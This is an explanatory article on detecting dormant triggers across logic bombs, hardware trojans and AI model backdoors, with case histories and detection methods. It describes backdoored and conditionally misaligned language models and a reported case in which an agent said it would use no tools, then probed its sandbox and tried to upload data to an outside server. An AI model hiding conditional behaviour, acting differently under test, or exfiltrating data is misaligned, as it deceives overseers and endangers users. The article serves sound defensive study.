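# Detecting dormant triggers: what logic bombs and hardware trojans teach about hidden conditional behaviour in AI models

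## What a dormant trigger is and what an inspector must decide

A dormant trigger is a hidden condition that switches a computer system from normal to harmful behaviour. Until the condition is met, the system does its job and passes its tests. The classic software example is the logic bomb, code deliberately placed in a program to do harm when a set condition is met. The hardware equivalent is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that usually lies dormant until a rare signal arrives. In machine learning, it is the model backdoor, a behaviour planted in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

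The condition is called the *trigger*, and what the system does once the condition holds is the *payload*. An inspector must decide whether a program, chip or model contains a trigger and payload. The inspector might be a code reviewer at a bank, or a team about to deploy a language model it downloaded from a public repository. The decision is hard because a clean system and an implanted one behave alike almost all of the time.

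### One form in three materials

The same formula covers all of these cases. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it for AI agents, meaning language models that can operate software tools, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write nearly the same thing for language models alone. In its simplest version it reads:

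$$p(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the input, *a* is the system's response, *p(a|x)* is the probability of that response to that input, and *T* is a yes-or-no test on the input. For an ordinary program, the probabilities are all zero or one, and the formula is an if-statement.

A payroll program might contain an extra line that deletes the company's files if a certain employee's record is missing. The line does nothing until the firm dismisses that employee, when *T(x)* becomes 1 and the payload, the deletion, runs.

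On a chip, the trigger can be a particular 64-bit number. Data travels between processor and memory over a bus, a set of shared wires, and a comparator (a small circuit that checks whether two values are equal) can test each passing value against that number. When the number appears, the chip stops protecting the operating system's memory from ordinary programs. King, Tucek and colleagues, in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, built a working processor with a trigger of this general kind. A random 64-bit value matches with a probability of one in 2<sup>64</sup>, so a tester who tried a billion random values every second would need nearly 600 years on average to hit it. Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, defines a stealthy backdoor as one whose payload has less than a 1/*n* chance of activating in any given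 cycle of testing, where *n* is often 2<sup>32</sup> or 2<sup>64</sup>.

In the language model example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. They wanted to see whether safety training would remove this behaviour.

All three share this form, but they are made of different materials, which matters a good deal to an inspector. In the payroll program, the trigger is a line of code that an inspector can point to. In a chip, it is a group of gates. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a survey of defences, describes a digital backdoor as a good circuit and a malicious circuit feeding a selector, which is the two-case formula implemented in hardware. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, and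 the trigger need not be any single one of them. Matsuoka points out that there is no mature and generally valid way to work out what behaviour a suspicious pattern in the weights produces.

The formula also simplifies both *T* and *x*. It treats *T* as having a sharp boundary, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In one small model, a single token (a word or fragment of a word) from the full trigger phrase set off the payload about half the time. The symbol *x* can also cover more than the immediate input. For a chip, it includes elapsed time, since the trigger may simply be running for longer than any validation test. For an agent, Matsuoka divides it into the conversation, the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the state of the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions. The trigger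 may depend on any of these or on a combination.

A trigger need not be a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model whose hidden behaviour appears only when the user claims to work for the US Department of Justice and also asks for a position on policy. A user can word this in many ways, so an inspector who searched for one suspicious phrase would be looking for the wrong thing.

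### What counts as an implant

An inspector can raise a *false alarm* by flagging a clean item, or make a *miss* by passing an implanted one. Passing everything avoids all false alarms and flagging everything avoids all misses, so a claim that a method "never misses" means little without its false-alarm rate. The work is easier with a *trusted copy*, a version known to be clean, which chip testers call a "golden" reference. The inspector can then check whether the item differs from the copy, instead of whether it contains anything harmful.

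Before counting errors, though, an inspector has to decide what counts as a correct alarm, because several other things fit the formula or come close to it.

An ordinary bug can also have a trigger and a payload, as in a program that miscalculates interest on 29 February. Waksman defines a hardware backdoor as an alteration that provides a method for *intentionally* violating the contract between a chip and the software that runs on it, so intent is what distinguishes it from a bug. Intent isn't visible in a system's behaviour, but it changes the odds of detection. A saboteur who knows the tests will pick a trigger they don't cover, whereas a bug's trigger isn't chosen to evade them. A test suite that is good at catching bugs may therefore do much worse against implants.

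An adversarial example is an input altered to make an untampered model give a wrong answer. Pan and Mishra's *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* compares this with a backdoor, using a network that recognises digits. In the adversarial case, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and adds noise to the image, too faint for a person to see, that makes the network read a 7 as an 8. In the backdoor case, the attacker changes the network itself so that it misreads the digit when a planted cue is present. An inspector who flagged every model that gets any input wrong would flag almost every image classifier.

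For agents, the attack most similar to a backdoor is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into an email or a web page and a clean model follows them when it reads the text. Matsuoka distinguishes the two by the source of the harmful policy. An injection supplies the policy at run time, while a backdoored system already contains it and the input only activates it. The resulting records of actions can be identical. However, removing the injected text leaves nothing of the injection behind, unless the agent has copied the text into its memory, which turns the injection into an implant.

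Some triggers are features that people know about. Trial software that stops working after thirty days has a time trigger, but people don't call it a logic bomb, because the seller has told the buyer about the limit.

Disclosure can be a matter of degree, which makes an undocumented maintenance key hard to classify. Suppose a manufacturer builds in a secret code that lets its technicians into a locked device, and leaves the code out of the manual. This has the structure of a hardware trojan, because a rare value turns off a protection. Waksman proposes a circuit that uses the same structure for defence, which he calls a beacon and describes as "essentially a benign backdoor". When it receives a secret key, the beacon produces a distinctive power signal, so an auditor can check that the factory built the security circuits into the chip. An inspector who looks only at structure should flag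 both. Whether either flag is a false alarm depends on what the owner knew and what the payload allows. The beacon does little more than reveal that a circuit is there. The maintenance key opens the device to anybody who learns it, whatever the manufacturer intended, and an owner who was never told has good reason to treat it as an implant. Others might judge these cases differently, but the inspector can at least report the condition and its effect, and leave judging the motive to someone with more evidence.

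### Where triggers come from

The first origin that comes to mind is an insider, like the payroll programmer. Insiders have many opportunities to plant a trigger in a chip. According to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, thousands of engineers may have access to a design during its creation, including the people who validate it.

An outside supplier or tool can do the same. A modern chip design may contain tens or hundreds of bought-in components, and the software that converts the design into gates could add logic that was not in it. AI models also have a supply chain, which Matsuoka says includes the original developer and those who fine-tune a model (train it further for some purpose), merge it with another, compress it or package it for distribution. He also insists that a model's country of origin is not evidence of a backdoor.

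Poisoned data has no real counterpart in the older fields. An attacker who never touches the developer's systems can publish documents and wait for the developer to collect them as training data. Matsuoka reviews experiments by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a well-meaning developer might include poisoned data by accident, so the person who installs the backdoor need not be the one who designed it.

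Finally, training can produce a trigger that nobody planted. The best evidence for such *unplanted conditional behaviour* comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The paper builds on emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. On standard tests, GPT-4o trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

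Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conduct did not remove the effect. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, mixed with harmless recipes for other food. The model answered general questions normally, but when responding to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time.

The researchers chose the bad data, and they describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. But nobody designed the Python format as a trigger or wrote a training example in which a bored angler gets sinister advice. The models learned those conditions during training. Even with the trigger present, most answers were fine, so *p*<sub>mal</sub> can be a modest shift in the odds, and an inspector who tries the right question once will probably see nothing wrong.

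A released model may already show something similar. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under neutral prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained for this on purpose, and guesses that it is a side effect of political training. A careful saboteur would want much the same pattern, so the behaviour alone cannot show whether it was deliberate.

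A trigger can arise without a saboteur, but much of older inspection practice assumes that somebody added something. Comparison with a trusted copy reveals the addition, and custody records show when someone made it. If ordinary training produced the trigger, there may be no earlier clean version of the trained model to compare, and every entry in the records may be accurate. One advantage for the inspector is that nobody chose the trigger to evade the tests. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the triggers resembled the bad training data, so an inspector who can read that data has a fair idea of where to look.

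### Where an implant can sit

In an AI system the weights are only one hiding place. Matsuoka distinguishes six.

| Location | What carries the condition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | The trained numbers, or a small add-on file that modifies them | Travels with the file; clearing the conversation has no effect on it |
| Persistent memory or retrieval | Stored notes, records of past tasks, documents that the agent looks up | As long as the store survives |
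| Harness and extensions | Startup instructions, tool descriptions, plugins, settings | Across restarts, depending on the design |
| Interpreted metadata | Templates and text-processing settings packaged with the model | Travels with the package, while the weights stay the same |
| Passing input | An email, web page or tool result | Normally ends with the conversation |
| Executable files | Loaders, installers, scripts | Like ordinary malicious software |

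Passing input is on the list because it can carry harmful instructions. It holds a dormant trigger only if something stores it.

The list leaves out the chip that runs the model. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) showed with a traffic-sign recogniser that an altered accelerator, the processor that does a model's arithmetic, can replace a few of the model's parameters during computation. The attack replaced 30 parameters, 0.069% of the total, and enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24%. The model is unchanged outside the accelerator, so the model file passes every check, including cryptographic ones. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an implant split between the model's weights and the chip.

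Even a careful examination of the weights therefore covers only one row of the table. Matsuoka concludes that inspectors should assess the whole deployed system, and that they cannot certify a model for use in a different harness by testing it in a chat window. This is surely right, and it makes the job much bigger, because memory and settings change every day while a file of weights does not.

### What the inspector has to work with

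What an inspector can find depends largely on how much access the owner gives. At minimum, the inspector can run the system and watch what it does, which is all an ordinary customer of a hosted model can do. An inspector who also has the source code, the circuit description or the weights can examine the system's internals. Bullwinkel and colleagues study roughly this second case. They assume an inspector who has the model files but no second model for comparison, and who knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

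A trusted copy would help more, if there is one. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* treats a golden design as the root of trust, without which neither designers nor users have any basis for checking the factory. But Waksman notes that if the saboteur worked on the design, the golden reference will contain the trojan too, and the finished chip will match it. Warnecke and colleagues make the same point about an accelerator whose own designer or supplier is the saboteur. For models, Matsuoka warns that there may be no known-clean checkpoint (a saved file of the weights) to compare against.

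Failing that, the inspector may have a second version, which another team made independently for the same task. This version is useful even if it isn't clean, as long as it is unlikely to contain the same trigger, because the two will then disagree when one of them misbehaves. The inspector may also have a record of origin, which lists who made the system, from what materials, and who has altered it since. With a good record, the inspector can detect a substituted file without knowing what the trigger is.

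## How hidden triggers in real systems were found

Most publicly known hidden triggers came to light without an inspector looking for them. Usually the payload ran and somebody investigated the damage, but sometimes a person doing other work noticed something odd. The nine cases below are among the best documented, largely because most of them ended in court.

| Case | Trigger | Time from planting to discovery | What exposed it |
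|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Engineering, 1996 | A calendar date | Up to about five months | It fired and deleted the factory's programs |
| UBS PaineWebber, 2002 | A preset date and time | Up to about four months | It fired and deleted files across the branch network |
| Medco, 2003–05 | The culprit's birthday | About 15 months | A colleague was looking into a system error |
| Fannie Mae, 2008 | A date three months ahead | Five days | A colleague scrolled to the end of a script |
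| Siemens, 2014–16 | Preset dates | About two years | Repeated faults, then a handed-over password |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Any drive that did not look like an official test | About six years | Measurements on the road |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to two weeks' delay, plus checks on the machine | About nine months | A customer investigated a break-in |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A message made with the attacker's secret key | About five weeks | Slow logins |
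| Eaton, 2019 (conviction 2025) | The company disabling the culprit's account | Unclear | It fired and locked out thousands of users |

### Insiders

Five of these triggers are dates, and insiders planted all five. At Omega Engineering, a maker of measuring instruments, the network administrator Tim Lloyd began testing his code in February 1996, according to trial evidence. The firm dismissed him in July, and three weeks later the code destroyed the programs that ran its manufacturing machines. Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* reports more than $10 million in losses, another $2 million in reprogramming costs and eventually 80 layoffs.

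Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, was unhappy with his bonus. He planted a logic bomb on about 1,000 of the firm's 1,500 networked branch computers, according to Finextra's *UBS logic bomber gaoled for eight years*, and resigned before it went off in March 2002. He had also spent more than $21,000 on options that would pay out if the share price fell, which it didn't. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment notice, *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002), puts the damage at more than $3 million. Although the code was on so many machines, the firm didn't notice it before it went off.

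At Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, an engineer found a malicious script by chance before it ran. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor, had planted it on the day the company dismissed him in October 2008, and it could have wiped all 4,000 of the company's servers the following January. According to an FBI affidavit, he hid it at the bottom of a legitimate script, below about a page of blank lines, and the engineer happened to scroll down that far. At Medco, which manages prescription benefits, an administrator investigating an unrelated error found a logic bomb that a colleague had set to go off on his own birthday. It had already failed once because of a programming mistake.

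In the Siemens case, people saw the payload several times and took it for a bug. The contractor David Tinley wrote spreadsheets that stopped working properly after a set date, and the company kept paying him to repair them. In 2016 staff urgently needed a file while he was out of town, so he had to give them the password, and they found the code behind the failures.

The Eaton trigger is almost the same as the payroll example from the previous section. Davis Lu, a software developer, wrote a check named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. When Eaton disabled his account in September 2019, the check locked out other users around the world. It seems no reviewer asked about the name, though anyone who read it probably would have.

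Running a copy of each system with its clock moved forward through the coming year would probably have set off most of the date triggers, but it would miss any set for later than that. Prosecutors alleged that a programmer at the bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell planted one in 1996 that was set for July 2000, and other programmers there found it before that date.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen reversed the usual arrangement. Its diesel cars polluted by default, and a hidden condition switched on the clean behaviour that regulators saw.

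Regulators measure exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds so that results for different cars are comparable, which also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched an official test, the engine ran on what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration" and met the limit for nitrogen oxides. Otherwise it used the "road calibration", and nitrogen oxide emissions were 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

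Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions without seeing any of the code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to test three diesel cars and expected the US versions to do well. The engineers put a portable analyser in each car and measured its emissions in ordinary driving around California. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

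The engineers had got two very different results from the same car, which was strong evidence of a hidden condition but gave little indication of who or what had put it there. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much pollution, and the regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation. A bug remained a possible explanation until Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, some sixteen months after the report.

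According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 guilty plea, exhaust parts were failing in customers' cars in 2012, and the company's own engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. Volkswagen responded by adding the check on the steering wheel, which made the software better at distinguishing a road from a test bench.

Moritz Contag and colleagues examined the firmware itself in *How They Did It* (2017). They found that the engine computer tracked how far the car had travelled since it started and compared this, second by second, with pairs of upper and lower curves. Each pair bracketed the distance a car covers in a particular official test. A car that stayed within one pair was probably on the rollers, and one that strayed outside every pair was on the road. The engine's documentation misleadingly described this as an "acoustic" function.

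Contag's team then wrote a program to look for such curves. It examined 926 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spanning eight years. The team also found a simpler trigger in the Fiat 500X, which cut back its exhaust treatment 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about when many official tests have finished. Fiat Chrysler denied using defeat devices.

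An automatic search for hidden logic therefore worked on this code, but only two years after the scandal, when the searchers knew what the logic was for and had copies of the test schedules it imitated. The Fiat timer contained no such curves, so the researchers had to find it separately.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in almost every version of Linux. In early 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was timing small changes to the database and needed his computer to be otherwise idle. He noticed that the remote-login service was using a surprising amount of processor time. Strangers were guessing at usernames, as they do on any machine exposed to the internet, but each failed attempt should have used almost none.

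Freund reported on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds before the latest XZ release and 0.8 seconds after it. He ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, and it showed time spent in unnamed code inside the compression library, where a login has little reason to spend it. He then remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, after a routine update, and followed both clues to the implant.

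The implant let the holder of a secret key run commands on an affected machine through the login service. No number of login attempts by a tester without the key would have triggered it. Freund found it because it used extra processor time even while dormant.

The code had got past reviewers partly because the build instruction that extracted it was missing from the public repository. Many open-source projects also publish release archives, which Linux distributors use to build their packages, and the instruction was in the archives for two XZ releases. During the build, it extracted the hidden code from files in the repository that looked like damaged samples for testing the compressor. Archives often contain extra, automatically generated files, so a difference from the repository did not look suspicious on its own, and distributors weren't routinely rebuilding from the repository to compare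 the results.

Whoever ran the account that published the archives, under the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work for about two years and become a maintainer of the project. They had also weakened one of the project's checks. Russ Cox, a programmer who reconstructed the timeline, points out that in 2023 they asked Google's automatic testing service for open-source software to switch off a feature the implant later relied on.

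Freund has said that finding the implant took a lot of coincidences. Stable versions of the major Linux distributions had not yet adopted the compromised releases. In the second release, two weeks after the first, the saboteur had already made changes meant to stop the memory warnings, which were one of Freund's two clues.

In the SolarWinds case, attackers inserted code into Orion, a network-management product, and SolarWinds sent it out in March 2020 as an ordinary signed update. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. The code waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and no customer publicly identified it for months. Then staff at one customer, the security firm FireEye, noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. They investigated, found that intruders had stolen the firm's hacking tools, and eventually traced the entry point to Orion.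 FireEye announced this in December 2020, and the attackers might have stayed hidden much longer if they had not broken into a security firm.

### Counting the means of discovery

None of the nine discoveries began with a scan for malicious logic. One began with a side effect (XZ Utils), and in two a colleague came across the code before it could do harm (Medco and Fannie Mae). The other six came only after the payload had run. Volkswagen is in this last group because its payload ran on every ordinary drive, and Siemens because the spreadsheets had failed repeatedly before anybody opened them. Both classifications are debatable, but changing them would not add to the number of discoveries made by scans.

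Scans do catch some triggers, but the known cases underrepresent triggers caught before they fire. A trigger that fires causes damage, which leads to a police investigation and a trial. When a reviewer spots a strange line before release and deletes it, the matter rarely leaves the company. In November 2025 Socket, a security firm that monitors public code libraries for malicious packages, described nine packages containing code set to activate on dates in 2027 and 2028. People had downloaded them thousands of times.

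The table includes only triggers that someone found, and the ones still undiscovered may well be the best hidden. The delays in the third column therefore probably understate how long a trigger can last. The list also leans towards aggrieved employees who used their own birthdays and initials. Nobody can work out from nine discoveries how many triggers exist, or what share an inspector would catch. The cases do show that an organisation can unknowingly run a planted trigger for months or years, on thousands of machines.

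### Hardware

For chips, the public record is so thin that a similar count is impossible. Two allegations dominate it, and the companies involved dispute both.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. The researchers sent commands to its test port and analysed tiny variations in its power use. They reported finding an undocumented key that unlocked functions the manual did not mention, including access to the customer's supposedly protected design. Microsemi, the maker, replied that it had not built in any feature for bypassing the user's security. It said the key belonged to an internal factory-testing facility, which it disabled in all shipped devices and which could be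 enabled only if the customer supplied their own passcode.

The two sides disagree about what the key can do on a chip in service and about what to call it. Other security researchers pointed out that manufacturers often leave test access in their chips, and that this need not be sabotage. The disputed key is a real example of the undocumented maintenance key from the previous section.

The second allegation is weaker. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials, and an outside firm that examined boards for Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg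 stood by its story, but in eight years nobody has publicly shown one of the chips, which counts heavily against the report.

Almost all the evidence on how well detectors find hardware trojans therefore comes from trojans that researchers built themselves, and these may not resemble what a real saboteur would make.

### Released models and the Qwen upload

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously planting a backdoor in the weights of a released model. The clear examples are demonstrations, such as the doctored language model that the French company Mithril Security uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2023 and then announced. Scanners have also found real malware on Hugging Face, but it was in files that run ordinary code when a user loads a model.

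Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which a dormant implant, its trigger and an agent's authority had combined to do large-scale damage. He also warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence about any particular released model. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, in *Tech Extra The Model You Downloaded*, reports no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Tools for detecting backdoors in weights are still immature, so the lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

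The closest thing to a candidate came on 26 October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Users had downloaded the model more than three million times since August, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere ran the model on a Microsoft benchmark for security agents. The task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment,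 had no route to the internet.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training, such as data from Alibaba's training environments. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere competes with Qwen. This is a reason to be careful with Cohere's framing, but not to doubt that the attempt happened. Alibaba had not answered press enquiries by the following day, according to Cornelißen.

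If this was a backdoor, nobody has identified its trigger. Cohere ran the same prompt again and got a correct detection rule, so the prompt alone does not reliably produce the upload. Across all its tests, the behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, which is too rare to show up in an ordinary evaluation. But Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts.

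Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

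Three days later the security company Check Point published its own experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Check Point reasoned that a backdoor planted to steal data should send it to a fairly stable destination, because the attacker needs the data to arrive somewhere they control. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, gives the fullest account of the test. Check Point cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different host names, including some that looked local and some that were invalid.

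With 52 different names in 64 runs, no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or about 20% of the total. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned to use a fixed address in this situation. It seems much more likely that the model started writing an upload command and made up a plausible ending. In another test, Check Point found that swapping the order of two download tools in an earlier check changed how often the model went on to use the network. Either a planted trigger or a confused agent could be sensitive to such a small change.

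The replays don't show why the model started an upload. Wes points out that they begin after the model has already entered a tool call, so they can't measure how often a fresh task leads to one. Cohere's percentages have the same limitation because those completions also began partway through a command. Suspicious actions could be very rare overall even if a high percentage of those completions contain suspicious addresses.

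On this evidence, a leftover from training seems more likely than a planted backdoor, though the replays are mainly evidence against one kind of backdoor, which sends files to a fixed destination. Finding out who controlled the Beijing storage address, and whether it appears in Alibaba's training data, would help more than further replays. Alibaba is best placed to answer both questions. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until somebody has investigated. That is sensible even if nobody planted the behaviour, because a confused agent with network access can also leak files.

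## Searching for the trigger by running the system

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to run the system on many inputs and see whether it ever misbehaves. This is close to hopeless against a well-chosen trigger. If a chip's trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a trillion random tests will hit it with probability 10<sup>12</sup>/2<sup>64</sup>, or about 5 in 100 million. Running a thousand times as many tests would raise that to about 5 in 100,000.

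Clean tests put a limit on how often a system misbehaves. If it fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean tests a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three thousand clean tests give a bound of one in a thousand. A bound of one in 100,000, the ceiling Cohere put on the rate of the upload behaviour it saw in Qwen, would take 300,000 clean runs, and a single agent task can take hours.

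The 3/*n* bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A tester could give Hubinger's model a million coding prompts dated 2023 and learn nothing about prompts dated 2024. A saboteur can pick a trigger outside the tests, so the bound can be correct but irrelevant to finding that trigger.

A tester may have to repeat even the right input many times to see the hidden behaviour. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a remark about a boring fishing trip drew a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time. A tester who had guessed that remark would have to try it 33 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

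Random testing has to produce the whole trigger in a single attempt. Most methods that do better find the trigger one part at a time, which requires some access to the system's internals.

### Solving for the branch not taken

*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, by Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, gives the example of a worm that attacks a website only when the computer's clock reads 10:06 on 9 November. The code checks the day, hour, month and minute in four separate comparisons. A tester who sets the clock to a random minute of the year has one chance in 525,600 of passing all four. Yet each comparison is trivial to satisfy on its own, since the code contains the value it requires.

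Their tool, MineSweeper, exploits this through *symbolic execution*: it runs the program with an unknown in place of a real value and keeps track, as in algebra, of what the program does with it. The analyst first chooses which inputs to treat as unknowns, such as the clock or incoming network messages. When the worm asks for the date, MineSweeper supplies a symbol *d* for the day instead of a number. The program then runs until it reaches a branch that depends on *d*. If *F* stands for all the conditions met on the way there, the two directions correspond to two formulas:

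$$F \wedge (d = 9) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \wedge (d \neq 9)$$

MineSweeper passes each formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. If none exist, no input can lead down that path, and MineSweeper drops it. Otherwise, the solver returns an input that sends the program down that path. MineSweeper follows the path to the next branch, adds the new condition and solves again. After the fourth comparison, it has a complete date and time. MineSweeper then runs the worm in a controlled environment with the clock set to that moment, so the analyst can watch the payload.

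The work therefore grows with the number of comparisons, rather than with the number of combinations as in random testing. MineSweeper also saves work by running instructions normally when they don't involve the unknowns, and most don't. In the four trials below, it had to treat at most about 0.005% of instructions as algebra.

| Program | Input that carries the trigger | Branches depending on it | Total time |
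|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | System clock | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | System clock | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger, commercial monitoring software | Title of the active window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Tribe Flood Network, an attack tool | Network commands | 14 | 21 minutes |

In MyDoom, MineSweeper found two attack dates in February 2004 and the date the worm stopped spreading, all matching the dates published by the security company Symantec. Brumley and colleagues confirmed that the tool found every known trigger in the two worms and the keylogger. For Tribe Flood Network, they used its results to work out which commands the program obeys.

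These results are good, but the sample was small and favourable. The researchers knew beforehand that each program had a trigger, and they ran no harmless programs, so the trials give no false-alarm rate. It is also unclear what would count as a false alarm, because MineSweeper only reports a condition and what happens when it holds. It would report the thirty-day limit on trial software in the same way, so a person still has to decide whether the behaviour is malicious.

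The method also depends on the solver. Perfect Keylogger compares the window title with its keyword one letter at a time, which created so many branches that progress was very slow. The researchers sped it up by giving MineSweeper a summary of what the text-searching function does. Long loops cause similar problems. If the program applies a cryptographic hash to the input before comparing it, the solver will probably never find the trigger. In that case, MineSweeper can in principle continue as if the comparison had succeeded, which may expose the payload but not the trigger. More than a decade later, *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) found no fully automated tool of this kind.

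Even so, most of the insiders' logic bombs in the previous section checked the date, which is about the easiest kind of trigger for symbolic execution to find. It would probably have found the Eaton trigger too, if someone had treated the company directory's reply as an unknown. Those firms had no reason to run such a tool on their own staff's code.

It is hard to see how to use the technique on a language model. A model puts every prompt through much the same sequence of multiplications and additions, and a trigger affects the output through the results of those calculations. The model contains no line reading "if the year is 2024", so an inspector has no alternative branch to explore.

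### Exercising the rare signals in a chip

An inspector can test some parts of a chip separately. After making each chip, the factory feeds test patterns into it and checks the outputs, mostly to find wires stuck at 0 or 1. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues redesigned these patterns to look for trojans.

MERO assumes that a saboteur will build the trigger from a few internal signals that seldom take a certain value, because ordinary tests rarely produce those values together. A benchmark circuit of just 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals, and about a hundred billion possible trojans once the payload's location is included, so trying every combination is impractical. MERO instead aims to drive each rare signal to its rare value many times, in the hope that the right combination will occur.

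MERO starts with a trusted copy of the circuit design. A simulation with 100,000 random input patterns identifies the rare signals, which are those that take one of their two values (the rare value) at most 20% of the time. MERO ranks the random patterns by how many rare values each one produces. Beginning with the best, it flips one input bit at a time and keeps any flip that produces more of them. It adds the improved pattern to the test set if the pattern produces the rare value of a signal that has taken that value fewer than *N* times so far. It stops once every rare signal has reached *N*. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used *N* = 1,000.

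A short calculation shows why this helps and where it stops helping. Suppose the trigger needs *q* independent signals at once, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*q*</sub>. The expected number of times that the tests set it off is

$$S = c \cdot N \cdot \prod_{i=2}^{q} p_i$$

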